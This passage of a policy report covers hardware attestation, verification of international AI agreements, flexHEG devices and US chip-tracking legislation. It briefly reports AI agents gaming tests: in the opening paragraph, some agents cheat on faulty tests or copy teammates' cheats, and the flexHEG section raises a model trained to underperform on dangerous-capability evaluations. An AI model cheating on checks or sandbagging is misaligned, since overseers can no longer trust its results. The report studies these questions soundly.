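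Vaid's results show how much switching models could matter. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, whereas most agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated. A company that had chosen Claude for this reason would want to know if its provider switched to another model. To rely on the result, it would also need the exact version tested and similar working conditions. Vaid cites another study, in a different setting, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A hash can confirm the version, but the company has to judge whether its agents work under conditions like those of the test.

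## Attestation as evidence for regulators and treaty inspectors

A company that buys AI services mainly wants to know which model is answering its questions. A regulator may also need to know what the provider's other computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring states to test how much each new frontier model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deploy it widely only if the risk is manageable. An attested test could show that one model had passed, but not that the state had no other, untested model in use.

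When the owner of the computers is a state, it also has more ways to cheat. Gloria Z points out that a state may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector, and may have a large intelligence service and influence over the chip maker. Inspectors would have to expect the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. Companies have little commercial reason to defend their products against such an opponent. A domestic regulator is better placed because it has legal authority over companies, but only within its own territory.

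### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Many proposals start with declarations. The operator of a data centre keeps a log, and an entry might record that a certain server ran model M on input X at a certain time and produced output Y. The log contains only hashes of the model and data, so the operator can keep the originals secret but cannot change them later without detection.

Gloria Z divides the inspectors' task into three checks. The first is whether a declaration is accurate, meaning that the work happened as described, with that model and that amount of computing. The second is whether the work followed the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safeguards switched on. The third is whether the log is complete, meaning that the computing it leaves out is below some small, known amount. Baker and colleagues split the third check into looking for unreported work in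 known data centres and looking for work in undeclared ones.

Attestation can help considerably with accuracy and compliance. If inspectors have examined the measured software and the hardware is sound, that software can hash the model, apply the filters and write the log itself. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether the rules make anyone safer is a separate question.

It is much harder to show that attestation reports account for everything that ran. Suppose an auditor checks the report of a confidential virtual machine and finds the approved model and monitoring software. The server's hypervisor can meanwhile start a second confidential virtual machine that runs another model without monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so software in the first cannot detect the second. The operator can then hide the extra computing time by overstating how long a declared job took. If it reports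 100 hours for a job that took 99, the log shows a fully occupied machine, although one hour was available for other work.

Even a small gap matters. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of the computing:

hidden computing = 1% × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

time to reach 10^24 operations = 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

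The total of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chips that ran at 40% of their rated speed would need about 290 days. But a data centre with 100,000 of these GPUs could use 1% of its capacity to reach the threshold in under 12 days and 10^25 operations in 116 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. To keep the hidden total below 10^24 for a year in the smaller data centre, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of its capacity.

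Inspectors could require every GPU to attest, but they would need a report on everything the chip did. A virtual machine's report covers only that virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its total operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware, so they are weak evidence against an owner who wants to falsify them. Researchers have also used performance counters to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines. Inspectors would receive no report from a chip that the owner never declared.

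### What exists and what needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. In September, Ansari applied the same scale to 20 mechanisms for governing models after training.

| Mechanism | Survey | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | April | Deployable now | Needs no new technology, but a lot of labour |
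| Attestation with commercial hardware | April | Near-term | Companies already sell the hardware |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | April | Needs research | Existing features do not protect a GPU from physical attack |
| Counting operations on the chip | April | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Attesting that a model ran in a TEE | September | Near-term | The hardware is on sale, but the large AI services studied do not offer this to customers |
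| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | September | Needs research | Only academic designs exist |

These ratings are mostly one reader's judgement of published work. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and for the September survey also examined the documentation of four large AI services. A second person rated seven of the survey's 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. One of the reasons given in April is already out of date. Ansari relied on a 2025 source for the claim that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested it on eight. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, so a smaller gap remains.

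The April survey found that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them.

In the September ratings, Ansari judged 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and rated attestation only partly effective because the state might compromise the chip maker's keys. Ansari also considers attestation one of the five mechanisms central to an international agreement. That judgement is about who could use attestation. Several states can set up a shared authority to check reports and agree to accept its findings, which one regulator cannot do alone. Attestation can therefore suit a treaty better than most alternatives, but it may still be too weak for a treaty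 to rely on.

Ansari proposes that violations involving chips should be detectable, the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on, and does not think the hardware has to be impossible to break. Even a state would struggle to cut open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, so a back door added during design or manufacture is the greater danger. This argument is convincing for attacks that need a specialised laboratory, but less so for today's servers, which attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat quickly and cheaply.

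### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could read it, including data from a hidden virtual machine. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

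Such devices, called flexHEGs, could support several kinds of claim:

- A developer used less than a stated amount of computing to train a model. The devices would combine their records, so the developer would not have to reveal the exact figure.
- Nobody has trained a model above a certain size on a given group of chips. This would amount to completeness for that group.
- A model got a certain score on a safety test, though a developer might have trained it to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
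- A model can run only on certain devices, with its safeguards in place.

The devices could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a large training run until several states approved it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed an update about every three months.

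Reporting and enforcement need different enclosures. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. An owner with the first kind can still break an agreement and risk getting caught, but the second kind takes away that ability. Schoen's owner override would have ruled out this power over other people's machines.

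When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, nobody had built a flexHEG or tested one against physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names the device's two parts, the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure, as the main difficulties. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than many small security circuits spread across the chip, but one successful attack on it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a flexHEG would slow the AI chip down. AI chips already in use have no tamper-proof enclosure, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that states would have to manage them separately.

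### Inspection without a trusted chip

Other researchers think that rival states will never agree on a chip to trust and should design inspections that do not need one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's cables instead. A gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stored the traffic. Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random. The operator would have to supply the matching data to a separate secure facility, where computers would rerun the declared work and compare the results.

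The operator fears that the inspectors' device will send out secrets along with the hashes, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends. The splitter divides a beam of light and contains no processor. The inspectors fear that the operator will hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in parts of it that can hold arbitrary numbers, so the gateway changes the timing and overwrites those numbers with random ones. Both sides generate the random numbers together, using a procedure that lets neither choose them.

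As with AFTUNE's random checks, a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. In practice, rerunning the same computation on the same model can give slightly different results, which could cause false alarms or give a cheater an excuse.

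Sampling also tests only the records that exist, and an operator can run a secret job without recording it. The gateway addresses this indirectly, because to get the results out, the operator would have to send them through a cable where inspectors record everything or carry them past the guards. Inspectors would still miss work whose results stayed inside the cluster, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the chips to catch more of it.

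Their design collects evidence without a trusted processor, but examining that evidence may still require one, because they leave the secure facility to others. Baker and colleagues say that small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built. Gloria Z describes rerunning the work in confidential virtual machines, which would again require attestation and trust in the chip maker. Alternatively, each side could rerun the work on its own computers and compare answers, so that neither has to depend on the other's chips. The operator would still have to make sure that the inspectors' computers released nothing except the result.

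Inspectors could also count the chips, work out how much computing they could have done, and subtract the work they had verified. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors. But real programs do not use a chip's full capacity, and nobody can yet predict exactly how much they will use. If the estimate for Gloria Z's data centre were off by 5% of capacity, an operator could hide that much and reach 10^24 operations in 23 days. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly indicate AI training. Programs that recognise training from power and network data have been right 95% of the time, but only when nobody was trying to fool them.

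Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence need no new technology. The other three use chip features, network taps and sensors. They think each of the six could be sufficient if states developed it fully, but they expect that a determined state could currently get around the technical ones. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

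| Approach | What inspectors must assume | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attested virtual machines | The chip maker is honest, its keys are secret, and the owner has not attacked the hardware | Other work on the same machine |
| Guarantee processors | The design, the factory and the enclosure are sound | Work on chips without one |
| Gateway and reruns | Every cable passes through the gateway, guards watch the building, and both sides accept the place where the reruns happen | Work whose results never leave |
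| Chip counts and sensors | They know how much computing the chips could have done | Hidden work smaller than the error in that estimate |
| Staff and intelligence sources | Somebody who knows about a violation will reveal it, or a spy will find it | Violations by a small, loyal group |

Only the last approach could reveal a data centre that nobody had declared. The others work on chips whose location the inspectors already know, so they depend on someone tracking chips after manufacture. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, which makes a register of new chips practical. But hidden chips may not need to be in one place. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds.

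### Whose chips and whose keys

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose processors produce most of the attestation reports described so far, are all American. Anyone who controls one of their root keys could certify a chip that does not exist and sign any measurement in its name. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would have to trust that the chip maker was not helping the owner. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre full of American chips, the operator would have to trust that the chips were not leaking its secrets. Gloria Z thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable, and calls their control of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

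Publishing the design of the security hardware would remove some of this distrust, because engineers from both countries could search it for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish their designs, and some Chromebooks contain chips with open designs. But a published design only shows what the factory was supposed to make, and chips have no equivalent of the reproducible builds that let sceptics check software. Inspectors could take a sample of chips apart and scan them, but Baker and colleagues say that matching such a scan to the published design is an unsolved problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Such an opponent might alter the chemical treatment of the silicon or swap one piece of silicon for another during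 packaging, and no later update could repair either change.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists ways for rivals to reach a design they could both accept: examining an existing one, developing a new one together, or using redundant designs. With redundancy, each side might supply its own guarantee processor, and a claim would count only if both processors signed it. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to get a false claim accepted, although it might still leak secrets.

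Dividing the keys has a similar effect. If a chip's certificate needed signatures from authorities in both countries, neither could certify a fake chip without the other's help. But if a genuine chip had a back door that made it record false measurements, its report would be wrong even though both signatures were valid. Guarding against such chips requires open designs and factory inspections. Gloria Z mentions deriving each chip's identity from tiny physical differences that nobody can copy, which would reduce dependence on whoever installs the keys. Somebody would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips. Requiring two signatures would also let each authority refuse to certify the other country's new chips during a dispute.

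If the United States and China divided the attestation keys between them, other countries would have no say in which chips or models counted as approved. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Many other countries rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes argues that restricting those models would push their use out of sight, and prefers chip-level attestation under an international body similar to the IAEA. Countries without keys would have reason to want a share of that body's authority.

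## Chip tracking laws and control over AI hardware, 2025 to 2026

The United States can set conditions on where American companies sell AI chips, although no international body controls the chips worldwide. It restricts sales of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but officials may need years to find and blacklist it.

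The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. By 4 December 2026 it was close to passing as part of a larger bill, but congressional leaders had not released the final text.

### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025, with the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the legislation. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It also required the department to study "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work.

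The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from that July, extended the deadline to a year, allowed inspections instead of electronic checks, added a clause about kill switches, and removed both studies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

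| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the checks must establish | Where the chip is | Whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | Optional for Commerce to require |

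Under the June amendment, Commerce could accept any of these methods, and could choose different ones for different regions or companies:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks by ping, in which a trusted server times the chip's reply to a signal;
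- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements by companies, not reports signed by the hardware, so a data centre could comply without using remote attestation.

The rules would cover only data-centre chips, and only outside the United States. They would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so they would not cover a chip that was already abroad and stayed with its owner. The Commerce Department could decide after two years that stronger checks were needed and take another two years to require them.

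*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that this is far too slow. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move evidence before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The Malaysian case supports this objection, since the smuggled chips were in the right building when they were inspected.

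In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the measures needed before being added to the bill. Of the other two measures, one would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

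### What a ping can establish

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips because the signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the alternative. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

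maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. If the nearest point in China is 2,000 km from the server, the chip cannot be in China. An answer after 20 milliseconds allows a distance of 3,000 km, so the chip might be in China or near the server on a slow network. The owner can only delay an answer, so it is hard to make a smuggled chip appear closer than it is.

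As with attestation reports, someone who copied the chip's secret key could have a computer in the approved country answer in the chip's place. CNAS acknowledges that commercial chips usually have no defences designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment of the options, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. The report compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. CSET prefers pings to other electronic location methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. It recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Pings also become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows.

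CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, is more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimates may differ partly because the software-only system has no inspectors to pay.

CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. The leads would be much weaker than proof of smuggling. Suppose a million chips are abroad, smugglers have taken 5,000 of them, and none of those 5,000 responds to a location check. If 1% of the rest also fail to respond because of faults or network problems, inspectors will have almost 15,000 unresponsive chips to investigate, two-thirds of which were not smuggled.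 Inspectors would also have to decide how to treat data centres that are deliberately kept offline.

Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the same ping test whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, and those centres did not need a US licence. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's new rule, which requires a licence above a certain amount of computing power. Centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. To enforce the rule, officials need information about customers as well as chips.

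### Nvidia's two positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster remembered the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

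Foster is a sponsor of the bill, but Nvidia's own software supports his account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are where they should be. This does not settle the industry's point that the requirements are untested, because a system that works well for customers locating their own chips can still fail against a smuggler trying to deceive it.

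On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory outside the United States for neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also apply the Commerce Department's new rental rules worldwide and create a team for national security and global intelligence. A new compliance chief will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia said the programmes strengthen oversight of how its technology is sold and how customers deploy and access it.

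Three days later, Huang told a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. By then, Nvidia was using contracts to impose much of what its industry association had opposed in legislation.

Chinese officials objected to chip tracking. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and said its policy also ruled out kill switches and spyware.

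The regulator published no evidence of a back door. But it had reason to worry about what future chips might contain, since the May version of the bill would have required a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. A Chinese buyer would find it hard to confirm Nvidia's denial independently, because much of the code in the security processors of Nvidia's GPUs is closed.

### From reporting a location to stopping a chip

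"Chip security" can mean four different powers, though supporters and opponents often argue about it as if it were one thing. Each power takes more control from the chip's owner than the last and gives it to whoever runs the system, which could be Nvidia, the US government, or both.

| Power | What the controller gains | What the owner can still do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
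| Location reports | Knowledge of roughly where the chip is | Run any program | Nvidia requires them from some customers; the Chip Security Act would allow them as one method |
| Workload reports | Knowledge of what the chip is computing | Run any program, but not privately | Absent from the June 2026 version of the bill |
| A licence to run | The power to stop the chip by not renewing the licence | Run the chip until the licence expires | Foster plans a separate bill |
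| An off switch | The power to stop the chip by sending a command | Run the chip until the command arrives | The June 2026 version does not direct Commerce to require one |

A location report leaves the machine working, but Nvidia can refuse to sell a customer more chips if it decides that the customer's existing ones have moved. An owner who disagrees keeps the existing chips and has time to appeal, find another supplier or correct a mistake.

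A workload report reveals much more, and might show that a company is training a large model or how much computing one of its customers uses. The details depend on what the measured software records, as with the monitoring systems that researchers have proposed for treaties. The owner can still run a program that the controller disapproves of, but the controller will find out.

If a chip needs a licence to keep running at full speed, the controller can restrict it simply by not renewing the licence. CNAS describes "offline licensing", in which a chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then slows down or turns off. At full speed, a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use up a licence for 5 × 10^21 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The owner would need the controller's continued approval to use a chip she had already paid for.

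An expiring licence can give a controller more dependable power than an off switch. An owner may be able to block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but the licence on a disconnected chip still expires. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Such a system could resemble a one-time registration or CNAS's expiring licence, depending on how often it repeated the check.

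CNAS also describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. It would let owners run ordinary programs but prevent them from combining thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The exporter could update the limit as AI methods changed. This is milder than switching the chips off, but it still lets someone other than the owner decide, after the sale, what the chips can do.

A clause in the Chip Security Act provides that nothing in its section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working in the wrong place. Supporters say the bill excludes the strongest of these powers, and *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches. But the clause does not prohibit a chip maker from adding one voluntarily, and it leaves the department's other export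 control powers intact.

### Evidence for the risks

A customer who needs Nvidia's chips has little choice about Nvidia's software. Demand exceeds supply, so the company decides which neoclouds can grow. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it will allocate any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

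Anderson and Schoen described this pressure in 2003 for PC owners, who would lose access to services if they refused attestation. Here, a company that refused would lose its supply of hardware. Nvidia could also use the customer lists to favour some neoclouds or to sell directly to their customers, though there is no public evidence that it has.

There is less evidence that chip tracking will exclude open systems. No published case shows a data centre losing its chips because it ran modified or open-source software. But a location check that works only with Nvidia's approved firmware or drivers would exclude open systems, much as Play Integrity does on phones. Under the bill, an owner with unusual software could accept inspections instead, but a neocloud that Nvidia requires to install Fleet Intelligence does not have that choice.

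The June amendment would let Commerce keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities have placed trackers, without the buyers' knowledge, in selected shipments that they were investigating. The public would know about the register, but it could cover every foreign owner, almost all of them innocent, whereas the trackers followed particular suspects.

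Fleet Intelligence is the clearest evidence that such systems acquire new purposes. Nvidia introduced it as a monitoring tool for customers, and less than a year later made it a condition of doing business with some of them, to combat smuggling. Rehman wants the Commerce Department's register to be compulsory partly because it could later help verify an AI treaty. That use might be worthwhile, but it is not the bill's reason for creating the register. Congress has narrowed the bill by dropping the studies of workload checks and chip modification. However, the bill still lets Commerce study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so a future administration could revive the dropped studies.

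Whoever controls the vendor can use the vendor's power over its customers. The US government can already stop future exports to a country it is in dispute with. A licence or off switch would also let it disable chips the country had already bought, including those in hospitals and banks. Nvidia might object, but it depends on the government for permission to export. In November 2026, after Huang had briefly resigned, President Trump publicly called for Apple's Tim Cook to run the company. This shows that a president was willing to press a private chip maker over who leads it, though nobody has shown that officials ordered Nvidia to act against a foreign customer's chips.

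A central system can also fail by accident. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper had a built-in way for officials to read private messages. In 1994, an AT&T researcher revealed a serious design flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

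The comparison with trusted computing fits some kinds of chip control better than others. A ping system does not need access to the data a chip is processing. If intruders broke into its servers, they might learn where thousands of AI chips were, which would help a thief steal them or a foreign air force bomb them. If intruders broke into a licensing system, they might stop the chips from working. An ordinary fault at the licensing company might also stop them, unless each licence lasted long enough for engineers to repair the fault. But a longer licence also gives a smuggler more time to use a stolen chip.

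### The case for tracking

CNAS also uses Clipper as a warning, but it concludes that engineers should design better mechanisms, not abandon them. Its strongest argument is that American officials restrict whole countries and classes of chip because they do not know who has a chip after its export. As AI methods improve, fewer or weaker chips will be enough to build a dangerous model, so officials will have to restrict more chips. If they could tell which chips had stayed with approved users, they could allow sales to more buyers.

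Chip tracking could leave many foreign owners freer than they are now, but only if the government then relaxes its export rules. A company that cannot buy any advanced chips gains more from getting a tracked one than it loses through the tracking. The original bill raised the prospect of larger and faster shipments to partner countries, and the June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend where the rules could be loosened, but neither requires Commerce to loosen them.

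A well-designed ping also reveals less than critics sometimes suggest, because it establishes only the chip's maximum distance from a server. It does not reveal a street address or what program the chip is running. An operator could narrow the area by using several servers, so privacy depends on the number of servers and the records they keep. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would do the checking, and that inspections would protect data centres with no outside connection.

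CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would make it harder for Nvidia to use location data against competitors or customers. It would not protect a foreign owner from the US government, which could withdraw the operator's certification. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for each chip's intended location, even after several sales. That would close a gap a smuggler could use, but it would concentrate the information that a careless or hostile operator could expose.

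Critics doubt that smugglers would cooperate with location checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the plan does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. This objection is persuasive against the idea that location checks would end smuggling, but less so against CSET's claim that they would make smuggling harder. A smuggler who now needs only a shell company would also have to explain missing chips or break their security.

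### What remains of the 2003 remedies

Schoen proposed owner override so that attestation could detect a virus without policing the machine's owner. Some location checks fit that purpose. For example, a cloud company wants to know if someone has stolen its GPUs, and an override that only the company could use would not help the thief. In a smuggling case, however, the suspect is often the buyer, who owns the chips. An override would defeat the check if it let the buyer report that the chips were still in Malaysia after they had left.

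If pings are used to check a chip's location, an owner would need more than a false measurement to hide that it is in China, because she cannot shorten the signal's delay. But Schoen also suggested giving owners their chips' signing keys, which would let a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Either remedy would remove the only kind of control that export officials want from the system.

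His "slow attestations", meant to make mass checking too expensive, would not do much to prevent it either. If each check took an hour, checking 100,000 GPUs once a month would need only about 137 computers running continuously, a trivial expense for Nvidia or the US government.

Two other proposals apply better to chip tracking. Schoen suggested certifying a chip only for named verifiers, and Bechtold wanted to regulate what verifiers could use reports for. A location system could combine the two if chips responded only to approved servers and those servers could check only whether a chip might be in a forbidden country. The law could bar Nvidia from using the results to allocate chips or set prices, and require the operator to delete old records.

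The June amendment contains a few such limits. It applies only to data centre chips outside the United States and targets diversion to particular countries, and Commerce is to prioritise confidentiality if it requires stronger checks. But the amendment sets no deadline for deleting the register, and it allows different requirements for different companies on grounds as broad as "foreign policy objectives". Those grounds are hardly narrower than the "security goals" that Schoen criticised in 2004.

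Bechtold also assumed that a regulator or court would punish misuse, but here the regulator itself demands the reports. The amendment adopts the procedures of the 2018 export control law, which exempts most decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A data centre in Malaysia that lost its chip supply because of a faulty location ping might have to appeal to Nvidia or to the department that had ruled against it.

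Limits on what chip tracking may be used for would also have to cover software updates. A chip that can only answer pings might later accept firmware that reports workloads or checks for a licence. The company that signs the firmware can add those functions, and an owner who refuses the update may miss security fixes. A public log of firmware versions, like those some AI services keep for their server software, would show owners that the firmware had changed, but not whether the update lets someone else stop their chips.
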